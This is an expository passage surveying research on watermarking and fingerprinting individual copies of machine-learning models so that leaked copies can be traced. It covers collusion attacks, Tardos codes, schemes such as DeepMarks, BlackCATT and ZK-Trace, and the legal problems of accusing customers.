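The tracing methods described so far mostly assume that a leaked model is one customer's copy. Two customers, or one customer with two licences under different names, can combine their copies into a model that matches neither. Researchers call this collusion. The colluders can compare their copies to see where they differ, average the weights, or take some layers from each copy. This requires no training data and hardly any computing power.

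Averaging works because the copies are nearly identical. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, and the owner changes it to 0.52 in Alice's copy and 0.48 in Bob's. The average is 0.50, so the mark in that weight is gone. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on 20 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each copy with its own triggers. Of these attacks, averaging two copies damaged the triggers most, while accuracy on the ordinary task stayed high.

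Combined copies can also point to an innocent person. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes sound recordings that carry a different hidden code for each user. Averaging several users' recordings can produce the code of someone who took no part.

Sun and colleagues left collusion to future work. Their copies are identical, so averaging them would achieve nothing, but an owner who makes the copies different cannot avoid the problem.

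### DeepMarks: marks that survive averaging

Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, designed a mark that the owner can still read after colluders have averaged it. Each customer has a codeword of v bits, which the owner writes into one layer of the model as follows:

1. The owner converts the codeword into signs b₁ to b_v, with +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0.
2. The owner chooses v secret lists of numbers, u₁ to u_v, which are at right angles to one another, so that the owner can measure the amount of each one separately in any mixture. The customer's fingerprint is the mixture f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + b_v u_v.
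3. The owner averages the layer's filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. This gives a list of numbers, w, that stays the same if somebody reorders the filters.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model with an extra term in the training loss:

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, X is a secret random matrix, and MSE is the mean squared error. The constant γ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly training pulls Xw towards the fingerprint.

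The owner reads a leaked file by calculating Xw and measuring how much of each list it contains. Each reading from an intact copy is close to +1 or −1. If colluders average their copies, each reading becomes the average of their signs. It stays close to +1 only where all of them have a 1, so the owner can find the 1s they share by treating readings above 0.85 as 1 and all others as 0.

Chen and colleagues choose the codewords so that these shared 1s reveal the colluders. Their example has seven customers:

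| Customer | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 1110001 |

(The design requires four 1s in each codeword. The published matrix appears to have a fifth for customer 4, which the table leaves out.)

Suppose that customers 6 and 7 average their copies:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
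| Customer 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Customer 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner reads 1100000. Only customers 6 and 7 have a 1 in both of the first two positions, so they are the colluders. The same method works for any two customers, because each of the 21 possible pairs shares 1s in a different pair of positions.

It fails with three colluders. Customers 4, 5 and 6 share only the 1 in the first position, which customer 7 also has, so the owner can't tell which three of the four colluded. The exact readings would help if the colluders contributed equally, but applying the 0.85 threshold discards them. For example, the third reading would be −1/3 for customers 4, 5 and 6, and +1/3 for customers 4, 5 and 7.

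Longer codewords protect against larger groups. If each codeword has v bits, of which k are 0, the codebook can serve v(v−1)/(k(k−1)) customers and identify up to k−1 colluders. With 343 bits and k = 7, it can serve 2,793 customers and identify up to six colluders.

### How DeepMarks performed

Chen and colleagues tested a 31-bit codebook for 31 customers, with k = 6, on a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier. They simulated 10,000 random groups of colluders for each group size. With up to five colluders, the owner found all of them and accused nobody else. With larger groups, the detection rate fell and eventually settled at 19.35% (6/31), the share of colluders an owner would catch on average by accusing six of the 31 customers at random.

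The limit of five also held after fine-tuning and after pruning up to 99% of the weights, and the marks did not lower accuracy. Detection rates were about the same for both classifiers, because once the owner can read the bits, the result depends only on the codebook. The simulations therefore mostly confirm the mathematics. Chen and colleagues write that they marked the first layer of filters, but averaging those filters in the digit classifier would leave only nine numbers, too few to hold 31 independent bits, so they may have marked a larger layer.

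A simpler design was also tested, in which each of 30 customers had one list of numbers instead of a codeword. Three colluders each left a reading of about 1/3, which was easy to detect. With seven, the readings were so weak that any threshold low enough to flag all the colluders would also have flagged customer 30, who was innocent.

A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues considered only averaging. Three colluders could instead add two of their copies and subtract the third. The copies differ so little that the resulting model should still work. With the 31-bit codebook, the owner would usually read a string with nine 0s from it. A single customer's codeword has six 0s, and averaging two or more copies produces at least eleven, so this string would match no customer or group. A search for the nearest match might still find the colluders, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

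### Tardos codes: protection against any combination

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) introduces a code that does not depend on how the colluders combine their copies. A film distributor can use such a code by making two almost identical versions of each short segment, labelled 0 and 1, and giving each customer a different sequence of versions.

The code relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a position only if their copies differ there. If three colluders all have version 1 of a segment, they can't tell what the mark is, so their pirated film will also have version 1. If their versions differ, they can use either one. Adding two DeepMarks copies and subtracting a third fits this assumption, since any reading that is the same in all three copies doesn't change.

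Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe the original procedure:

1. For each position, the owner draws a secret probability p. To do this, the owner picks an angle r at random between almost 0° and almost 90° and sets p = sin² r, which makes values near 0 and 1 the most common.
2. The owner gives each customer a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
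3. After a leak, the owner looks at every position where the leaked copy has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 there gains √((1−p)/p) points, and a customer who has a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)) points.
4. The owner accuses everyone whose total exceeds 20ck. Here c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, and k is ln(1/ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent customer.

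If p is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. Few customers have a 1 in that position, so a match is strong evidence. If p is 0.9, a match adds only a third of a point. An innocent customer's expected score is zero in both cases. For p = 0.1, it is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.

The extreme values of p also limit what colluders can change. Three colluders all have the same bit 25% of the time if p is 0.5, but 73% of the time if p is 0.1.

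### Why the length grows with the square

*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) analyses a later version that also scores the positions where the leaked copy has a 0. The reason for the square is easier to see in this version.

Suppose the code has m positions. An innocent customer's score is the sum of m random steps with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1, so it usually ends up within about √m of zero. The colluders' combined score rises by about 2/π, or 0.64, per position, whatever strategy they choose. With c colluders, the average colluder therefore scores about 2m/(πc). For that score to stand out by z times the typical innocent score, the owner needs

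2m/(πc) = z√m, so m = (π²/4) · z² · c²

Doubling the number of colluders halves their average score, and the owner needs four times as many positions to make up for it. If innocent scores follow a bell curve, an error rate of ε requires z² to be about 2 ln(1/ε), which gives

m ≈ (π²/2) · c² · ln(1/ε) ≈ 4.93 · c² · ln(1/ε)

Laarhoven and de Weger proved that this length is enough when the number of colluders is large. Smaller groups need a larger constant, and Tardos's original proof used 100. For three colluders and an error rate of one in a million, the original code needs 100 × 3² × 14 = 12,600 bits, where 14 is ln(1,000,000) rounded up. The chance that all three colluders escape is then less than 1 in 30,000.

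Later work shortened the code considerably. The table gives the length for the same three colluders and the same error rate.

| Basis | Constant | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's proof | 100 | 12,600 |
| Blayer and Tassa's proof | 85 | 10,710 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger's proof | 23.79 | 2,959 |
| Blayer and Tassa's simulations | Under 8 | About 1,000 |

This error rate applies to each innocent customer, so an owner with many customers needs a lower one. Laarhoven and de Weger give an example in which an owner with a million customers accepts a 0.1% chance of accusing anyone innocent and a 50% chance of catching nobody. The constant is then 10.89, and handling three colluders requires 2,032 bits. Blayer and Tassa consider a high chance of missing the colluders reasonable, because pirates tend to repeat their actions and the owner will have another opportunity to catch them.

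No code can have a constant below 2 for large groups. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reported that no practical scheme had reached this limit. *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) then reached it with a new way of scoring customers. For large groups, the colluders' best strategy is to copy each position from a randomly chosen member. If the owner knows in advance that they will use a weaker strategy, the code's length only needs to grow in proportion to the number of colluders. For example, if the colluders always choose their most common bit, Laarhoven's constants imply that a code against ten colluders can be about one-sixth as long.

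### Fitting the code into a model

A film has room for thousands of marked segments, but many model watermarks hold only a few dozen bits. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* that so few bits may not be enough for a tracing code.

Liu and colleagues use Tardos-style codewords in PPMoE, their scheme for language models. They report that it withstands averaging by groups up to a size that depends on the codebook and the number of customers. A rough calculation suggests that this size is small for codewords of 16 symbols with four options each. The average of two copies contains half of each copy's adapters, so an owner who has the weights may find two different symbols in one position. If the owner chose the symbols uniformly at random, an innocent customer's codeword would have about a two-in-a-million chance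 of matching the mixture. Among 10,000 customers, the owner would almost certainly find only the two colluders. With three colluders, one or two innocent customers would typically match as well. Longer codewords would reduce these false matches, but the owner would have to train more adapters.

### When the owner can only send queries

An owner who can read the weights can predict how averaging changes a mark in them. The effect on triggers is harder to predict, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their answers. If Alice's copy calls a trigger a cat and Bob's calls it a dog, the averaged model might call it a truck, which breaks the marking assumption. Because that answer matches neither label, it lowers both colluders' scores and makes them look less guilty.

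Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, measured how often this happens. They trained 100 copies of a small digit classifier on the same 1,000 triggers, all images of random noise, with a different list of labels for each copy. They chose the labels and scored the customers using a version of the Tardos code for more than two symbols, which Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012) had analysed in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*.

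With 100 customers and a single leaker, the owner needed 18 queries on average when customers shared triggers, compared with about 600 if each customer had separate triggers. The owner scores every customer after each answer and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Stopping early also keeps the unused triggers secret for later cases.

The researchers then averaged the copies in 500 random groups of each size. The table shows the share of triggers for which the averaged model gave a label that none of the colluders had.

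| Further attack | One leaker | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Pruning 80% of the weights | 19.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The owner still caught at least one colluder in every test, including 2,500 groups of six, because the remaining triggers provided enough evidence. Triggers made from real digits worked less well because averaging tends to restore the correct answer. Tracing failed when the copies started from different initial weights.

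A perfect record with up to six colluders is encouraging, but digits are an easy task and the network had only four layers.

### Tracing fails in federated learning

Hospitals or companies that cannot share their data can still train a model together through federated learning. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends its weight changes to a central aggregator, which combines the changes from all participants and returns an updated copy. Every participant therefore has a copy it could leak, just as a customer could.

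Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, applied their earlier method to this setting, again with digits and 100 copies. After each round, the aggregator retrained every copy on its own trigger labels. The copies learned these labels almost perfectly, and the owner could identify a single leaker every time. But when groups averaged their copies, the owner caught nobody in 497 of 500 groups of two and in all 500 groups of six. A single leaker who fine-tuned their copy escaped 84% of the time.

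The researchers found that the federated copies used very few neurons to recognise the triggers, which probably made the marks fragile. To spread the marks more widely, they switched off a random fifth of the neurons at each training step, a standard technique called dropout. With dropout, they caught at least one colluder in every simulated group. Catching one took 97 queries on average for groups of six that also pruned the averaged model.

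They had also put a mark directly into the weights, using a separate list of numbers for each participant. This mark needed no repair. After six colluders averaged and pruned their copies, it still identified all six and no one else.

### BlackCATT: training against simulated collusion

Dropout did not solve the problem in larger networks, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found when they developed BlackCATT. Their method instead has the aggregator simulate collusion during training. For each participant's copy θⱼ, the aggregator picks five other copies at random, averages θⱼ with each of them in turn, and trains θⱼ to minimise

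L = CE(Wⱼ, θⱼ) + 0.1 · Σ min(CE(Wⱼ, θ_avg), CE(Wₘ, θ_avg))

Here θ_avg is the average of participant j's and participant m's copies, and Wⱼ and Wₘ are the triggers with each participant's labels. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a model's answers fit the labels. The first term trains the copy to give its own labels. The second trains it so that the averaged model's answers stay close to those of at least one colluder. Taking the smaller of the two errors lets training settle on whichever is easier to reduce.

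The aggregator also adjusts the 250 triggers so that even small differences between copies produce different labels. In some networks the copies diverge during training, which spoils the shared updates. To prevent this, the aggregator trains the copies to give similar answers on 500 pictures of paintings unrelated to the task.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested 20 participants in most experiments and up to 60 in others. The table shows how often the owner caught nobody when colluders averaged their copies after different numbers of training rounds. The owner used the final version of the triggers in each case.

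| Network and task | Round | Accuracy | Two colluders missed | Five colluders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

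BlackCATT works well against two colluders at the end of training, but participants receive a new copy long before then. Those who leak after 250 rounds lose only about one percentage point of accuracy and are much harder to catch. Keeping old triggers helps in some cases. With the triggers from round 250, the owner missed 8% of the pairs who leaked ResNet-18 copies from that round, but still missed 63% of the pairs who leaked VGG-16 copies.

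The method also withstood most attempts to combine copies by picking layers from them at random. When colluders averaged their copies and then pruned and fine-tuned the result, the owner was still likely to catch groups of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set the permitted rate of false accusations at one in a million and saw none, but they ran far too few tests to confirm such a low rate. They therefore repeated the analysis with a limit of 10%. The owner never accused the wrong participant when there were one or two colluders, and did so at most 4.2% of the time when there were five. When they tested 250 unmarked models that nobody had stolen, the owner accused somebody 8.4% of the time, which is within the limit but close to it.

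The false-accusation formula assumes that the triggers are unrelated to the labels, which is no longer strictly true once the aggregator has adjusted the triggers to suit the labels. Spreading the labels almost evenly among the classes had worked best in earlier studies. In BlackCATT, however, it sometimes led to false accusations against particular participants after colluders had pruned and retrained a VGG-16 model, so Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues chose a less even spread.

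BlackCATT was tested only on classifiers, and not against distillation or combinations that subtract one copy from others. It also assumes that the aggregator is honest and that all participants have similar data. BlackCATT trains all the copies together, but a company that sells finished models can't adjust copies it has already delivered when a new customer arrives, so it would have to prepare a stock of copies in advance.

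### Copies that break when combined

An owner can also try to make the combined model useless. Fei and colleagues do this for image generators by reordering, rescaling and flipping the signs of units in each customer's decoder without changing its pictures. If Alice's copy stores a value as 0.6 and Bob's copy stores it as −0.6, both copies work, but the average is zero.

When two customers averaged their copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, the pictures got worse, and the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 23 to 79. This measure compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. With earlier marking methods, averaged copies still produced good pictures, and their marks no longer matched any of the colluding customers.

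This defence needs no long codewords, and it works before a leak instead of after one. But colluders who know about it could try to match up the units in their copies and undo the differences in order, scale and sign before averaging. If they succeeded, they would have a working model, and the owner would have no code for tracing them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that the defence is also unsuitable for federated learning, because participants have to combine their updates to train the model.

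## From a matching copy to an accusation

Once a tracing test has matched a leaked model to Alice's copy, the owner may want to cancel her licence, demand compensation or take her to court. Before acting, the owner needs to know how often the test identifies the wrong customer, and how much even a correct match proves about Alice.

### Searching a long customer list

Suppose that a test wrongly matches an innocent customer once in 10,000 comparisons. That is probably good enough for checking a single suspect. But an owner who compares a leaked model with the marks of 1,000 innocent customers will name at least one of them with probability

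1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

if the comparisons are independent. To bring this risk down to one in a million, the owner needs a false-match rate of about one in a billion per customer.

| False matches per customer | 10 innocent customers | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.01% |

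Erased marks make a match less trustworthy. Suppose that half of all leakers erase their marks, and that the test has the 1-in-10,000 false-match rate and searches 1,000 innocent customers. Out of 100 leaks, the test will match only the leaker in about 45 cases, and a single innocent customer and no one else in four or five cases. When the test matches exactly one customer, that customer will therefore be innocent about one time in eleven.

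Other evidence can make a false match much less likely. If access logs narrow the list to five suspects, the chance falls to 0.05%. Mistral had only a few early customers, so even a fairly crude mark could have been useful there.

No experiment on model tracing comes close to measuring a false-accusation rate of one in a billion. That would take about three billion independent comparisons without an error. Fan and colleagues tested ten copies, each against one wrong customer's frames, and made no false accusation. A method that named the wrong customer 26% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing ten such tests.

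The owner therefore has to calculate the rate. If each customer's codeword consists of 30 random bits and the owner reads all of them correctly, another customer's codeword has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. This calculation covers only coincidence, and leaves out clerical mistakes and copies that respond to other customers' triggers, as Alice's VGG-16 copy did. If the owner's staff send one customer in 10,000 the wrong file, that matters far more than the chance of a coincidental match. Clerical mistakes are easy to make, and Fan and colleagues apparently made one when they swapped columns in their fine-tuning results.

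### The customer and the leaker

A correct match shows whose copy leaked. In Fan and colleagues' scenario, Eve steals the copy from an honest customer, but they still hold the customer responsible. They argue that the customers, Alice and Bob, must protect the owner's copyright because they have a right to use the model but do not own it. Fan and colleagues want tracing to help the owner hold the customer to account for the leak.

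A contract could make the customer pay for a leak regardless of fault, much as someone who rents equipment may have to pay if it is stolen. This has some merit, because the customer decides who can open the file and how to store it, and the owner usually can't supervise either. It would also give customers a reason to protect their copies.

But the match is no evidence that the customer was careless. A customer with good security can still lose a file to a skilled intruder or a dishonest employee. Strict liability might also discourage customers from reporting a theft quickly. The leak may not even have come from the customer. If the owner keeps a duplicate of each delivered copy, Alice's copy could leak from the owner's servers, and the file would be identical to one leaked from hers. Fan and colleagues' rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide who bears the cost, if the customer has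 agreed to it, but a poor basis for accusing anyone of theft.

Better cryptography doesn't remove this problem. In *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997), Pfitzmann and Waidner designed a scheme that gives a seller proof of whose copy leaked. They noted that a real trial would still have to consider whether somebody stole the data from an honest buyer. Their guarantee for buyers covers only those who keep their copies secret. An owner could narrow the search by marking a separate copy for each of a customer's offices or machines, but the owner would then have more copies to manage, and the customer would have several copies to combine.

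### Planting a mark

In all the per-copy schemes described so far, the owner knows every mark and can make any customer's copy. Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that the owner therefore finds nothing in a leaked copy that the owner couldn't have made up. A dishonest owner could post Alice's copy anonymously, pretend to discover it and demand compensation. An employee of the owner could do the same to hide a theft. Neither Alice nor the owner could prove whether she was framed, so a guilty customer could also claim to have been framed.

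Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues (2010), in *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes*, found that an owner can frame a customer without making a copy. Scores in a Tardos code depend on the secret probability p for each position. An innocent customer shares many common bits with a leaked copy. These matches should add little to the customer's score, but an owner who lies about p afterwards can score them as matches on rare bits, which add much more.

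The owner can create the false values by picking positions at random and drawing new values of p from the usual distribution. With the settings for three colluders, each agreement in a changed position then adds 2.16 points on average, and each disagreement subtracts the same amount. If the colluders copied each position from a randomly chosen member, an innocent customer agrees with the leaked copy in three-quarters of the positions and gains an average of 1.08 points per change. In a code of 1,000 bits, the average colluder scores about 212 points, so the owner needs to change about 196 positions, or 20%, to raise an innocent customer to that score. In Charpentier and colleagues' simulations, changing 20% to 30% of the positions was enough to raise ten innocent customers above the colluders' original scores.

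A judge who inspects the new values will find nothing odd, because they follow the right distribution. The owner can also invent matching codewords for the other customers. To expose the fraud, the judge would have to ask uninvolved customers for their copies.

### Registering marks in advance

An owner can rule out this kind of fraud by registering the marks before delivering any copies. To do this, the owner publishes a dated cryptographic commitment, which hides the codewords and probabilities until a dispute and lets the judge detect any change to them. The customer can also sign a receipt for a particular copy, which makes it harder for either side to lie about who received what.

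Registration doesn't stop the owner from posting the registered copy. For that, the owner must not know the whole mark.

### Marks the owner never fully sees

Cryptographers introduced asymmetric fingerprinting in 1996 to solve this problem. The buyer contributes a secret to the mark, and the seller never sees the finished copy. If the seller later finds that copy in circulation, it can prove to others which buyer the copy belonged to, because the seller couldn't have made it.

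Tardos codes make this harder. Each bit must be a 1 with the right secret probability, so customers can't simply choose their own bits. Charpentier and colleagues solved this as follows:

1. For each position, the owner prepares about a hundred encrypted boxes. If p is 0.3, 30% of them contain a 1 and the rest a 0. The owner publishes the boxes in a directory that nobody can alter.
2. The owner offers the customer the keys to these boxes, each in a case locked with the owner's padlock. The customer picks a case, adds a second padlock and sends it back. The owner removes its own padlock without learning which key is inside, and the customer removes the other. The customer can now open one box, which gives one bit of the codeword.
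3. The owner uses the same trick in reverse to learn about half of the customer's bits. The customer doesn't know which half.
4. The customer sends the whole codeword to the owner in encrypted form. The owner uses it to assemble an encrypted copy, choosing between two versions of each segment without seeing the choice, and only the customer can decrypt the result. The owner checks some of the bits it already knows, to catch customers who lie about their codewords.
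5. After a leak, the owner scores the half it knows and gives a judge a list of suspects. The judge obtains the remaining keys from the owner and the suspects and scores the full codewords.

The judge can reach a verdict using only the bits the owner never saw, so the owner would gain nothing by planting the half it knew. This protection makes the code about twice as long, because each half must be long enough to work alone. It still requires a trusted judge.

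Other schemes have had practical problems. *PSUM* (2017), on distributing films and music, says asymmetric schemes need complex protocols, high bandwidth and heavy computation, and accepts a trusted third party in exchange for a simpler scheme. *Lime* (2014) reports that in several protocols where the buyer makes hidden choices, the seller could still cheat during the exchange. Its own protocol adds a signed message recording what the buyer asked for.

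The method is also difficult to transfer to models. A film seller can prepare two versions of each scene, but an owner who trains Alice's copy to answer her triggers has to know the triggers. PPMoE is a better fit because it builds each copy by adding ready-made adapters to the original weights, and some encryption schemes allow numbers to be added without decrypting them. But with Paillier encryption, which Charpentier and colleagues suggest, and a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights would grow from 14 gigabytes to about 3.6 terabytes unless the owner packed several weights into each encrypted number. Having a third party mark the copies and deliver them directly would probably be more practical, but the owner would have to trust that party with the model.

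### ZK-Trace

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) combines registered marks with a calculated limit on false accusations. Its setting is a network of monitoring stations that jointly train a classifier to recognise interference with satellite navigation. A station that leaks its copy could help an attacker find jamming signals that the network misses.

Each station has a public mark in the shared model and a secret Tardos codeword in its own copy. The codeword identifies the copy if it leaks. It is either 512 bits, stored in the network's scaling weights, or 2,048 bits, stored in the network's internal responses to chosen inputs. Each station also has a private credential, and it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the credential without revealing it.

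After reading the bits of a leaked copy, the owner calculates how often a random codeword would score as highly against those exact bits. For N stations and a threshold z, the limit is

P(any innocent station exceeds z) ≤ N · e^(−αz) · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₙ

Here Mᵢ is the average value of e^(α × points) for an innocent station at position i, and α is a positive number chosen to make the limit as low as possible. The owner makes a certified accusation only if the limit is no more than one false naming in 1,000 investigations. A high score without a passing certificate counts only as a lead.

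Karim and colleagues tested this rule with the 512-bit codewords and ten simulated stations, using real satellite-navigation recordings and CIFAR-10. It identified the source of all 160 single copies and at least one colluder in 712 of 720 averaged pairs, and it never named an innocent station. In a related test, a DeepMarks-style code named innocent stations in half of the simulated coalitions, because it relies on the owner reading every bit correctly.

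The 880 tests are too few to confirm the limit on false accusations. A method that named innocent stations three times as often as allowed would still have had a 7% chance of naming none in these tests. The evidence for the limit is mathematical. A stricter limit requires relatively little extra codeword length, because the length grows with the logarithm of the ratio of N to the error rate. Going from ten stations and a risk of one in 1,000 to a thousand customers and a risk of one in a million would require a codeword only about 2.25 times as long.

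The 512-bit mark lowered a copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and the longer mark lowered it by 4.8 to 6.1. Training a new model to imitate only the leaked copy's answers erased both marks.

The limit also assumes that whoever made the leaked copy knew nothing about an innocent station's codeword, but someone framing that station would know it. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that registration stops the owner from substituting a different codeword but not from embedding the registered one again, so they assume an honest owner. The zero-knowledge proof doesn't help an accused station either, because a leaker and an innocent station can both hold valid credentials. ZK-Trace therefore protects well against coincidental matches but not at all against a dishonest owner.

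### False claims of ownership

Researchers have done more work on a related fraud, in which somebody claims to own a model that another company trained independently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that this fraud is possible even if the accuser must register its triggers before the other model exists.

The accuser trains its own model on similar data and makes adversarial images that fool it. Such images often fool other models in the same way. To make them more reliable, the accuser trains a few extra models and adjusts the images until they fool those too. It then registers the images as ordinary watermark triggers. When a rival releases a model, that model gives the "secret" answers.

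Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked six ownership tests with false claims, which succeeded against all six on every dataset at the decision threshold they considered most realistic. On CIFAR-10, an independent model gave the registered answer to 94% of the forged triggers for one well-known watermark, and the threshold was 29%. Their false claim to own the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service also succeeded, because the model matched 68% of the triggers and the threshold was 42%. Making each set of triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the extra models.

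Tests that examine a model's existing traits rather than a planted mark have similar weaknesses. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three such methods. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack that made two unrelated language models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, look closely related under a test that uses their weights. The attack used specially chosen inputs and changed neither model.

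These results apply only partly to naming a customer. Images that fool every model will work on Bob's copy as well as Alice's, so they can't separate the two. An independent classifier also can't give the eleventh answer that PCPT checks for. But a dishonest owner could register images that fool every model as Alice's triggers, wait for a competitor's model to match, and accuse her of leaking to the competitor. Without registration, the fraud is easier, since the owner can take a copy that Bob leaked, find images that only this copy misclassifies, and present them as Alice's triggers.

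A judge can catch the first fraud by trying the triggers on independently trained models and on other customers' copies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the judge generate the triggers, and *iSeal* (2025) has the judge assign the test queries. For per-copy watermarks, the judge would have to take part in every delivery, and the owner would still learn the triggers while training the copy. The judge's involvement would prevent fake triggers but would not stop someone from planting a genuine copy.

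### Judges on paper and in court

Researchers often write as if identifying the customer leads directly to legal consequences. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) treats identification as necessary for legal accountability, and Liu and colleagues, in their PPMoE work, assume that an owner may obtain a suspect's weights through a court order. In most of these papers, the judge is a party in the protocol who checks registrations and recalculates scores. Charpentier and colleagues, Karim and colleagues, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues all describe such a judge, but none discusses a court case, contract term or official guidance that treats a match as evidence.

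The protocols also differ in what they require from the accused. Charpentier and colleagues' judge needs keys that the customer has kept, perhaps for years. Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that a buyer may have forgotten the password that protects such secrets, or died without passing it on. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation*, therefore designed a scheme in which the seller can convince an arbiter without the buyer's help. This makes accusations easier to bring, so it is more important that the seller can't fabricate evidence. Pfitzmann and Waidner considered weakening the seller's protection but refused to weaken the buyer's, because they thought a wrongful finding of guilt was much worse than some lost revenue.
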